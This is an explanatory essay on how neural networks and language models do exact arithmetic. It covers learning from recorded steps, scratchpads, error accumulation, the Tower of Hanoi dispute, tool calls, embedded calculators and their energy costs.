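The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a system that Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015, came closer to exactness. In 2017 Jonathon Cai, Richard Shin and Dawn Song trained a recursive version, which handles a small part of a problem and then calls itself on the rest. It learned addition from 200 recorded calculations with operands of up to three digits and could then add 5,000-digit numbers. Each call involves only a limited number of possible situations, so the researchers could check them all and prove that the network would add correctly at any length. But its training records spelled out which subroutine called which, and when, so the network was learning the steps of a program whose structure people had already designed.

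### Gold's theorem

A network that isn't given the program may be unable to learn it from sums and their answers alone. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from its inputs and outputs. In his setup, the learner sees the function's value at one input after another, guesses a program after each value, and succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct one.

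Suppose a learner could see the outputs of any computable function one by one and eventually settle on a correct guess for the function. After a few outputs, it makes a guess. The remaining outputs might all be 0 or all be 1, and the guess can be right for at most one of these continuations. If the outputs follow a continuation for which the guess is wrong, the learner must eventually change it. A program can find a point where this happens by trying both continuations side by side. It can then keep the outputs up to that point and repeat the process forever. Because a program generates these outputs, they form a computable function, but the learner never settles on a guess for it, which contradicts the assumption.

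Gold proved that no general method can recover every procedure from its results. This doesn't prevent a network from learning addition, because a learner that always guessed "addition" would be right whenever the function was addition. Papazov and colleagues give Gold's theorem as their reason for showing a network more than results.

The network was trained on records of an expert's calculations. The records show every step but not what the expert keeps in mind, such as a carry. Papazov and Flammarion had proved in 2025 that such records are enough to identify any computable procedure eventually, but their proof relies on trying out candidate programs one after another, which takes exponentially long. They also proved that no method can learn every such procedure from a reasonably small set of records. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether gradient descent can learn a particular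 procedure from a few records.

### Learning from recorded steps

Papazov and colleagues published those experiments in November 2026. They write a problem such as 478+356 on a grid of squares that extends without limit in every direction. An agent stands on one square. At each step it reads the symbol there, writes a symbol in its place, and either moves to a neighbouring square or stops. The researchers wrote a program that performs the school method in this way, and recorded what it read and wrote and where it moved.

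The network that learns from these records, the controller, is very simple. It remembers a list of numbers *h*, which for decimal addition has 19 entries. For each symbol *x* that it might read, it has three matrices of weights:

new *h* = A[*x*] *h*

scores for the symbol to write = B[*x*] *h*

scores for the move = C[*x*] *h*

The agent takes the action with the highest score. The controller has no attention or feed-forward layers, and its only memory is *h*. The operands, the answer and any unfinished work stay on the grid, as they would on a pupil's paper, so the controller doesn't need more memory for longer numbers.

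For decimal addition, the training set contained 250 recorded calculations, including all 100 sums of two single digits. No operand had more than three digits. Gradient descent adjusted the weights to predict the next action in each record. To pass the test at a given length, a controller had to take the right action at every step for ten random sums and for all 100 sums of repeated digits, such as 999…9 + 111…1. The repeated-digit sums include the kind of input on which the Neural GPU had failed. Several controllers passed at 5,000 digits, the longest length tested.

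| Task | Weights | Recorded calculations | Longest operands in training | Length passed (longest tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

To add two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s, the agent has to take 50,070,010 steps back and forth between them, and a single wrong step would count as failure. By comparison, transformers trained with coupled position labels generalized to numbers about seven times as long as those in their training data.

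Papazov and colleagues used the same method to train a controller to follow instructions written on the grid. It had 4,335 weights and learned from 75 records of five small programs, but it also carried out five programs it had never seen. On the binary tasks, two older kinds of recurrent network passed the same tests as the team's own controller, so the recorded steps and the unlimited grid seem to matter more than the controller's exact design.

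The results depend on the training settings. Only some learning-rate schedules worked, and the researchers tried each schedule for their main controller with only one random seed. Longer training did not always help.

Researchers also haven't explained why the controllers learned the general rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller for binary addition that matches the expert program exactly on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so even a complete set of short records wouldn't distinguish the two. The faulty controller needs 14 internal states, while the expert has 11. Some of the trained controllers had room for 22 or 33 states, enough to learn the faulty version, yet five of the six controllers of each larger size passed the test. Gradient descent seems to favour the general rule in this setting.

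### From a trained network to a proof

A perfect score at 5,000 digits does not prove that a controller is correct at every length, and the faulty controller shows how a short test can mislead. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such agents, a test length that would be enough to show that they always behave alike. A proof therefore has to rely on the structure of the particular controller.

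To find that structure, they ran a trained controller on random problems, collected the values of its list *h*, and treated each cluster of values as one state. If the same state and symbol led to conflicting results, they merged states or started again with smaller clusters. This produced a finite table in which every entry has the form "in this state, on reading this symbol, write that, move there and go to that state". In a second version of the controller, the weights are probabilities. Extra training pushed these close to 0 or 1, and choosing the most probable option each time gave the table directly.

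A table like this is an ordinary small program that people can reason about. The proof matches each state of the table to a phase of the expert's calculation and shows that every permitted step preserves the match. The table has finitely many entries, so software can check them all. Induction then extends the result from one step to a calculation of any length, much as the column equation does for a chip's adder. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. The proofs cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, for operands of any length, and the controller that follows instructions.

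The proofs apply to the extracted tables. For the network itself, they hold only under further assumptions. With the clustering method, no future calculation may ever produce a value of *h* that departs from the table. The evidence for this is that the table stopped changing after 23 sampled calculations. With the probability version, the condition is

lead of the right action > leakage + 2 × rounding error

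The lead is the smallest margin by which the right action outscores any other when the controller is in a pure state. Leakage is the furthest that *h* gets from a pure state. Rounding error counts twice because it can both lower the right action's score and raise another's. The researchers measured very small leakage, but they didn't prove that it stays small over calculations of unlimited length.

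Anyone who needs certainty can run the extracted table instead of the network, since the table is exact without these assumptions. But then a conventional program does the adding, and training was a way to find that program.

### How a general language model differs

Each of these systems does one job and needs its input in a fixed layout. MicroAdder reads two operands padded to ten digits, and its position waves encode that arrangement. It can't take an eleventh digit or a word problem. The grid controllers work on numbers of any length, but each needs the problem laid out on an empty grid, and the researchers trained separate weights for binary and decimal numbers and for addition and multiplication.

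In every case, someone who already knew how to add passed that knowledge on. Litzenberger put it into the weights and Zarechnev into the mix of training sums. Papazov and colleagues put it into the recorded steps, which came from a program they had written. Nobody could write such a program for most of what a language model does. Litzenberger says that setting weights by hand is possible for addition but not for writing poetry.

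A language model also uses the same weights for addition, poetry and everything else. The proofs were possible because the controller's entire memory was a short list of numbers that fell into a few clusters. In a language model, most internal values have nothing to do with the sum. To prove that it adds correctly, researchers would first have to separate the part that adds from the rest.

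## Does writing out the steps make a model exact?

A general language model has no separate adder that anyone could prove correct, but it can write out the school method and read its own work. Writing out the steps makes models much more accurate on long sums and products, but not exact, partly because a model can still get a step wrong and the risk of a mistake grows with the length of the text.

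### Text as working memory

A single forward pass allows only a fixed amount of calculation, so *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed having the model write its intermediate results into a scratchpad before it answers. Longer problems then get more forward passes, and the scratchpad stores the carries.

Writing a result down also removes small errors, because the model must choose one token. If its internal estimate of a carry is 0.9 and it writes 1, the next step reads an exact 1, much as a logic gate restores a weakened voltage. But if noise makes the model write the wrong digit, the next step uses that digit as if it were correct.

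Writing out the steps also reduces how much a network has to learn. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, break 7 × 26 into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A network that writes these steps needs to learn only single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition, so it can solve 7 × 26 even if its training contained no two-digit products, which a network that answers at once has to learn directly. They estimate that the memory needed to multiply grows with the square of the number of digits without steps, but stays about constant with them. It stays constant only if the network also splits up the additions, since sums like 140 + 42 get longer as the operands do.

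### A complete scratchpad

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* describes a detailed scratchpad for addition. For 478 + 356 it would look roughly like this, where A is the answer so far and C is the carry:

```
[4,7,8] has 3 digits. [3,5,6] has 3 digits.
[4,7,8] + [3,5,6], A=[], C=0: 8+6+0=14, write 4, carry 1
[4,7] + [3,5], A=[4], C=1: 7+5+1=13, write 3, carry 1
[4] + [3], A=[3,4], C=1: 4+3+1=8, write 8, carry 0
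[] + [], A=[8,3,4], C=0, end
834
```

Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one. It also drops the digits already used, so the model always adds the last digit of each list and never has to find a position in the middle of a long number. The drawback is that this scratchpad takes well over a hundred characters to produce three digits.

### Early gains

Nye and colleagues trained language models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote the steps could add numbers of these lengths, while even the largest model without steps could not. On sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without steps failed completely, but those with steps improved as they got bigger. On another task, finding the value of a polynomial such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1, writing the steps raised an 8-billion-weight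 model's accuracy from 31.8 to only 50.7 percent.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* reports that writing out the steps reduces the training a network needs. A network with 10.6 million weights got just over 85 percent right after training on 10,000 sums of up to three digits without steps. With a short scratchpad of only the digits and carries, it reached 100 percent after 2,000 examples, and with the detailed scratchpad it needed 1,000. But the networks still struggled with sums longer than those in training, and even with a length inside the training range if that length had been left out.

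In another experiment, the researchers filled the short scratchpad with random digits and carries but kept the final answers correct. The network needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. It must have learned to get the answer without using the written digits, so written steps don't prove that the answer came from them.

In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), Zhou, Nova and colleagues taught Codex, an OpenAI model, the method without changing its weights. Their prompt contained three worked sums with every step explained. They were concerned that ordinary worked examples are ambiguous. In 182 + 376, for example, the ones column (2 + 6) produces no carry and the tens column (8 + 7) does, so a model could conclude that a carry occurs when one digit is odd and the other even. Their prompt therefore shows the calculation behind each carry.

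| Task | Length tested | Best other prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 | 16.7% | 65.6% |
| Multiplication (one number below 1,000) | 7 | 5.5% | 79.7% |
| Parity | 20 | 50.0% | 95.0% |

The examples in the addition prompt had answers of at most five digits, so the model was applying the method to much longer numbers than the examples did. It also seems to have relied on its steps, since every correct sum had only correct steps, and accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers put a mistake into every step of the examples. Whether a model uses its written steps may therefore depend on how it learned to write them.

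When the researchers mixed the long examples into a prompt for word problems, the model got worse at working out what to add. Handing the sums to a second copy of the model, given only the addition prompt, raised the accuracy of the additions from 61.9 to 98.4 percent. But the share of problems that the first copy set up correctly fell from 70.6 to 57.7 percent.

### Steps that are too large

A scratchpad helps only if the model can do each step in one forward pass. The tiny transformer that multiplied 983 by 43 got all six partial products right and then added them wrongly. Its scratchpad format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, and *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* suggests adding them one at a time instead:

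36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700

38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900

41,900 + 240 = 42,140

42,140 + 120 = 42,260

42,260 + 9 = 42,269

This proposal is still untested, but a similar change helped with long division. A network of the same design solved 1 of 25 division problems, even after long training, when its scratchpad made it guess large parts of the quotient. With a scratchpad that produced one digit of the quotient at a time and a new training schedule, it solved 14 of 25. On a larger test with single-digit divisors, the improved network solved 260 of 300.

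A model that does each small step well can also fail when it has to combine many of them. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They first taught it the separate operations, such as picking out a digit, multiplying two digits and adding a carry, and it got at least 99 percent of each right. After further training on complete written solutions, it solved 42.1 percent of whole problems, compared with 13.5 percent for a model trained only on the complete solutions.

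If the errors were independent and each digit of the longer number needed each operation once, those accuracies would combine to about 91 percent for a five-digit number. The model was much less reliable in a long calculation than on isolated operations. Some failures may come from unfinished replies, since the researchers had to prompt the model repeatedly to get complete solutions.

A mistake in one step can also affect the steps that follow. Zhang and colleagues describe this with two quantities: φ, which measures how much the model's answer changes when a sub-question changes slightly, and δ, which measures how much the next sub-question changes when the earlier text does. In the simplest case, a bound on the final error grows with the number of steps, *K*, by the factor

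1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(*K* − 2)

Over 21 steps this factor is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, exactly 20 if φδ is 1, and about 6,600 if φδ is 1.5. They also proved that without such limits on the model and the steps, even a tiny error can make the final answer completely wrong. Column addition is fairly stable because a wrong carry changes the next column by only 1 and the error usually spreads no further, but the answer is still wrong under exact match.

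### Noise that builds up with length

The formula that Raju and Netrapalli derived for accumulating errors in written reasoning rests on four assumptions:

1. For a given prompt, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of an ideal one that makes no errors.
2. It writes a wrong token when its final list of numbers differs from the ideal list by more than a threshold, τ.
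3. The largest such difference during a reply has *q* components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation.
4. That standard deviation grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*, so that it equals σ*c* for some constant σ.

The fourth assumption is the least obvious, because independent errors would partly cancel and the standard deviation would grow only with the square root of the length. Raju and Netrapalli expect many of the errors to point in the same direction and add up, because the same weights process every token and the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits. Together the assumptions give

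accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the integral of *t*^(*s* − 1) *e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The noise rate *r* is *q*σ²/τ², where *q* is the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. This number roughly reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.

With *q* = 2 the formula becomes simple. The error is then a random point in a plane, and the model is right if the point falls inside a circle of radius τ. The probability of that is

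accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this formula, for *r* = 0.0001, with a model in which every step has the same independent chance of going wrong. That chance is about 0.46 percent, which makes the two agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Accumulating noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
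| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Independent errors lower the success rate from the first step, while accumulating noise does almost no harm until the task reaches a certain length. The coin-flip model of close carries, which Bie and colleagues fitted to replies meant to contain only the answer, assumes independent errors. If errors are independent, splitting a task does not help, because two fresh runs of 50 steps both succeed 63 percent of the time, the same as one run of 100. If noise accumulates and each run starts with a clean text, splitting helps, and both runs succeed 96 percent of the time.

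Raju and Netrapalli fitted *r* and *q* separately for each model and task. The table summarizes the results for all eight tasks by the length 1/√*r*, at which the fitted curves give an accuracy between about 55 and 75 percent.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiplying by one number and adding another | 102 | 45 | 132 |
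| Choosing non-adjacent list entries with the largest total | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Writing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Adding decimal numbers | 16 | 16 | no fit |
| Adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Adding binary numbers | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying 7,869 by a longer number | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Prescribing the steps of addition extended the usable length for Flash and DeepSeek R1, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic results follow the curve. The formula overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. The fits are otherwise good, but they support the shape of the curve more strongly than the mechanism, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and Raju and Netrapalli didn't look inside the models. A version of the formula that assumes independent errors, so that the standard deviation grows with the square root of the length, fitted the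 data equally well on average. They preferred the other version because its values of *q* were easier to interpret.

If attention strays to irrelevant tokens, as their account holds, labels might help the model find the right ones. They had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9, then multiply the polynomials and carry at the end. The power of *x* marks each digit's column. This raised Flash's length on the multiplication task from 7 digits to 16, beyond the 11 that Pro managed with the ordinary prompt.

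### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for *n* disks is 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles it, but the rule for choosing the next move stays the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models that reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse"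 and concluded that the models fail to use explicit algorithms.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected that the tests measured something else. The larger versions of River Crossing, another of the puzzles, had no solution, yet models scored zero for not finding one. Listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit rules out a full list for more than 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were right, though there were few trials.

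The objection about River Crossing is sound, but the token limit doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, even though the list for nine disks needs only about 5,000 tokens, and suggests that they cut their answers short. One model did write that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. The programs show that the models can state the method, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves.

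Raju and Netrapalli tested directly how well models carry out the steps. They fixed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at ten disks, gave the disks random labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and asked for only the first *c* moves. The prompt also gave the rule for which disk to move at step *n*, which is to write *n* in binary and find the rightmost 1. Step 6 is 110, whose rightmost 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as *c* grew, and it followed their formula. They conclude that accuracy falls because small random errors accumulate, not because reasoning collapses.

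Their formula also shows why a gradual decline can look like a collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. For *q* = 2 and *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 92 percent for six disks (63 moves), 46 percent for seven (127 moves), 14 percent for eight and 4 percent for nine. Shojaee and colleagues could answer that a model that goes wrong even when given the rule is failing to execute an algorithm, and Raju and Netrapalli's data don't contradict that. The two groups mainly disagree about whether to call unreliable execution a failure of reasoning.

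### Voting on every step

A scratchpad stores intermediate results, but nothing in it checks that each one follows from the last, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a way to add such checks, using the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers made separate calls to a language model for each move, so that no call had to read a long history. They discarded replies that showed signs of trouble and kept asking for each move until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes.

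A small lead is enough if each reply is usually right. Suppose a reply gives the correct move with probability *p*, and otherwise always the same wrong move, which is the worst case for voting. If replies are independent, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

For *p* = 0.99, every extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead, *k* | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
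|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

With a lead of four, the model answers about four times per move on average. The researchers completed the puzzle without error. By the same reasoning as for test sums, a perfect run of this length gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate per move was below about 3 in a million.

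Engineers correct errors in a similar way when they send each bit several times and let the receiver take the majority. Voting works only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. If a model gets a particular step wrong more often than right, voting makes the wrong answer almost certain, just as every Pentium with the faulty table gave the same wrong quotient.

Voting also requires a task that splits into small steps and something to keep track of them. In the million-step run, the system's designers divided the task into single moves. For a long sum, the equivalent would be a program that gives the model one column at a time and stores the carry. The AdderBoard contest forbids this kind of loop.

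## Does giving the model a calculator close the gap?

Chatbots, unlike entries in the AdderBoard contest, can send a sum to ordinary software, which calculates it exactly. The model can still specify the wrong calculation or misuse the result.

### One tool call

Suppose a user asks what a £478 printer and a £356 desk cost together.

1. The model recognises that the question needs a calculation. In practice, this means that its training has made a request to a tool the most probable next piece of text.
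2. It writes the request one token at a time, for example `print(478 + 356)`.
3. The software that runs the model detects the end of the request, pauses the model and passes the code to a Python interpreter. The interpreter usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage.
4. The interpreter turns the digits into binary, a processor's adder adds them, and the interpreter turns the result back into the text 834.
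5. The software inserts 834 into the text and restarts the model, which writes "Together they cost £834."

Copying digits into a request is easier than adding them, because each digit depends on only one earlier digit and there are no carries. But the network does the copying, so nothing guarantees it. *Sketchpad* states the general rule for a chain of exact calculations:

probability of a wrong answer ≤ P(wrong calculation) + P(wrong input) + P(wrong use of the results)

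A working calculator brings the first term close to zero and leaves the other two as they were.

### From marked-up solutions to code

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on worked solutions to school word problems in which they had marked each calculation. When the model wrote a marked expression, a calculator filled in the result. A year later, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, which write the whole solution as a Python program. The Python interpreter does the arithmetic and stores the intermediate results. With this method, OpenAI's Codex scored 15 percentage points higher on school word problems than Google's much larger PaLM, which reasoned in words.

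Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, learned where to call a tool without people marking the places. The model inserted possible calls into its own training text, and the researchers kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

Tzamos (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that models now normally compute by writing code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on long sums when it could run code. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) tested a calculator without leaving any decisions to the model. A conventional program recognised 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits by their form and sent them to Python, which solved them all. Without help, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B solved 15.7 percent and Qwen 3.5 4B solved 47.3 percent.

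### What still goes wrong

Some errors return when the model has to make the request itself. *Sketchpad* measured them for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on 780 problems with new wordings. The tool was a "sheet" for exact arithmetic, which the model calls much as it would call a calculator.

| | Four examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Needed calls that the model made | 80.9% | 98.9% |
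| Calls that were needed | 97.1% | 99.4% |

Without training, the model skipped the tool in about one in five cases that called for it. Training nearly eliminated this error, but the model still sometimes wrote the wrong calculation. It wrote the correct one for 98.3 percent of expressions that already appeared in the text, 96.7 percent of equations and 92.8 percent of word problems, where it had to work out what to calculate from a story. Expressions already in the text need little more than copying, so the model probably misread or miscopied operands in less than 2 percent of them.

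The exact tool also didn't make this model better at word problems overall. On 1,069 fresh problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the trained model got 49.1 percent right with the tool, while the original model got 54.9 percent right without it. On the 619 problems where the trained model called the tool, it solved 327 and the original solved 368. The loss was about as large on the problems where it didn't call the tool, so the paper attributes it to weaker multi-step reasoning after the extra training. Larger models have more spare capacity, and these figures are weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes.

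A model can also make a mistake when it copies a result into its answer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the output of its own program. Bie and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Sah found that the form of a result matters too. In one version, an exact circuit inside Granite wrote its results as single digits, although Granite normally reads numbers in tokens of up to three digits. Accuracy on 60 word problems fell from 68.3 to 36.7 percent. In 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong, the circuit had computed the right number, but the model often misread it, for instance as a decimal or as several separate numbers.

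### A calculator between two layers

A tool call uses extra tokens and requires the model to write the problem as text and read the answer back as text. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) avoids both by placing a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B, just after the first layer. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds 17 million new ones.

The calculator runs once, when the user's question ends and the reply begins. An attention step finds the tokens that contain the operands and the operation, and produces probabilities for each digit. The module picks the most probable digits and operation, and ordinary integer instructions on the graphics processor compute the result. A second trained part then feeds the digits of the result into the positions where the model writes its answer. A gate, a learned number that can be close to zero, controls how much the result affects each position,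 so the module can have little effect when there is nothing to calculate.

Gradient descent can't use the final answer to train the part that reads the operands. A slight change in a weight normally leaves the chosen digits the same, so the answer doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Dietz and Klakow therefore gave that part its own training target, the correct operands and operation, much as Bai and colleagues used the running sums as a target for their network.

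The test used a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits and compared the model with the same Llama model after ordinary further training on the same data.

| Operation | Llama 3.1 8B, further training only | PaLM, 535 billion weights | Llama 3.1 8B with the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 91% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 97% | 98% |

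The comparison with PaLM is loose, because PaLM had only examples in its prompt. The calculator is exact at these lengths, so most of the remaining 1 or 2 percent of errors probably arise when the network reads the operands or writes the answer.

This version of the module has a fixed maximum length of 10 digits. Dietz and Klakow consider this a minor problem, since 99 percent of the numbers in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, have at most four digits. A more serious limit is that they tested only single calculations in simple, fixed phrasings and left word problems for later work.

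OccamLLM, from 2024, also avoids the text exchange. It uses a language model's internal values to control a separate network built from exact operations, and its developers reported 100 percent accuracy on single operations, including logarithms and square roots. Less intrusive methods have had mixed results. The programmer Alvaro Videla tried to detect a calculation in a model's internal values and insert the correct result. *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly* (Posch, 2026) reports that this partly worked but was ultimately a failure.

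### Programs compiled into weights

Tzamos and colleagues at the company Percepta went further and set a transformer's weights so that it runs whole programs. The network is tiny, with seven layers and 18 attention heads, and it represents each token as a list of 36 numbers. Its weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple set of instructions that compilers can translate C programs into. To add 3 and 5, the network reads instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. It then writes out the effect of each instruction, token by token, and reaches 8 without calling outside software.

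A computer overwrites its memory, but a transformer can only add to its text. It therefore has to look back to find what it last wrote to a memory cell, and attention can do this exactly. Suppose that the entry for cell *j* has the key (2*j*, −*j*²) and that the network looks up cell *i* with the query (*i*, 1). The score is then

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

which is highest when *j* equals *i*. (Tzamos's post leaves out the minus sign, but the lookup needs it.) For cell 3, the scores of cells 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The network uses hard attention, so it reads only cell 3.

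Each key consists of two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. The highest-scoring point always lies on the outer edge of these points, so the software needs to search only that edge instead of every earlier token. This makes the network fast enough to write more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and to run programs for millions of steps. The network solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

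The network is as reliable as the program it runs and has the same limits. The instruction in Tzamos's example adds 32-bit numbers, so it overflows as a 32-bit adder does. The network is also not a chatbot. *Loom* (2026), which describes a rival design, points out that Percepta's record of the calculation grows for as long as the program runs, while the rival design keeps the program and all its data in a table of fixed size.

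Other developers have put a processor inside a model that can hold a conversation. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two such projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, which extend Qwen3.5-4B with layers that imitate a processor. Such a processor can run any program that fits, but very slowly. QwenPU must generate about 53,000 tokens to produce one token of text from a language model with only 260,000 weights. Part of the difficulty is that the host model's 16-bit format cannot store every whole number above 256 exactly, so larger values need extra circuitry.

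Sah instead used a program to calculate the weights of circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying, and inserted them into Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B without training. The circuits have their own entries in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, so they hardly disturb the rest of the model. On the same 1,200 problems, accuracy rose from 15.7 to 97.1 percent for Granite and from 47.3 to 99.5 percent for Qwen. With ordinary further training on 12,800 examples, the models reached only 42 and 62 percent on a similar test.

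Granite's circuits themselves made a few mistakes in 16-bit arithmetic because rounding sometimes pushed a carry over its threshold. They made none with 32-bit numbers, so a carry that is almost 1 can cause errors even in weights that nobody trained. The circuits accept operands of up to six digits, but they can multiply numbers only if these have at most seven digits in total, and they can't divide.

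### A trained network as the calculator

*Sketchpad* instead has a network do every step of the arithmetic, while a conventional program keeps track of the current position in the problem. The program lays the problem out on a grid and shows the network, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a picture of three cells, such as an 8, a 6 and an empty carry cell. In one forward pass, the network outputs the digit 4, the carry 1 and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves on to the next column.

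The network receives only the three cells and the name of the operation, so there are only 2,446 possible inputs. Before training, it got 12 of them right. After training, it got all of them right on the laptop that was to run it, so it is right on numbers of any length as long as the surrounding program is correct. The same argument applies to a chip's adder, where checking eight cases is enough.

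The network has something like a logic gate's noise margin. In the closest case, the right token scored 3.02 points higher than the next-best token, so errors of less than 1.51 in the scores can't change any output. *Sketchpad* also proves that no finite set of tests could give this guarantee if each step could read the earlier ones, as in ordinary written reasoning.

The system answered all 220 of its long test problems correctly, including sums of 1,000 digits. It is slow, at about a tenth of a second per step.

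### What one addition costs

Sah reports that Granite, a model with 3.66 billion weights, uses 6.86 billion operations for its calculation. That matches one forward pass, which uses nearly every weight for one multiplication and one addition. A processor computes 478 + 356 = 834 with one addition instruction. Granite can write 834 as a single token, so answering immediately takes one forward pass, or roughly 7 billion times as many operations.

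The difference in energy is larger, since the hardware also has to fetch the weights from memory. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that adding two 32-bit whole numbers took about 0.1 picojoules, or 10⁻¹³ joules, on the chips of the time. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured about 3 joules per token for Qwen3-235B, a large model, on a server with eight graphics processors. This gives

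3 J ÷ 10⁻¹³ J = 3 × 10¹³

so one token uses as much energy as about 30 trillion additions. The measurement covers only the graphics processors. Data centres use more in total.

A tool call uses more energy than an addition, because the model still has to write the request and the reply, but it uses far less than long reasoning. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, models that reason at length use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on one calculation. The table applies the figure of 3 joules to each case and assumes 20 tokens for a tool call.

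| Way of getting the answer | Tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 1 | 3 J |
| Tool call | 20 | 60 J |
| Written reasoning, low end | 5,000 | 15,000 J (about 4 watt-hours) |
| Written reasoning, high end | 30,000 | 90,000 J (25 watt-hours) |

These figures are rough because energy per token varies several-fold between models, and Yang and Armour found that tokens late in a long reply use two to five times as much energy as early ones. By these figures, a tool call uses 99.6 to 99.9 percent less energy than written reasoning. Circuits inside the network could make even the tool call unnecessary. Sah's circuits add only about 0.04 percent to Granite's operations, though they run on every token, even when there is nothing to calculate.

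### If tools work, does the gap matter?

A calculator largely closes the gap for anyone who only needs correct arithmetic. Dietz and Klakow, who built an alternative to tools, accept that a model with a calculator can solve arithmetic problems of any size. The leading models also need help less often than they used to. In *Sketchpad*'s comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product of numbers with up to 20 digits right and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

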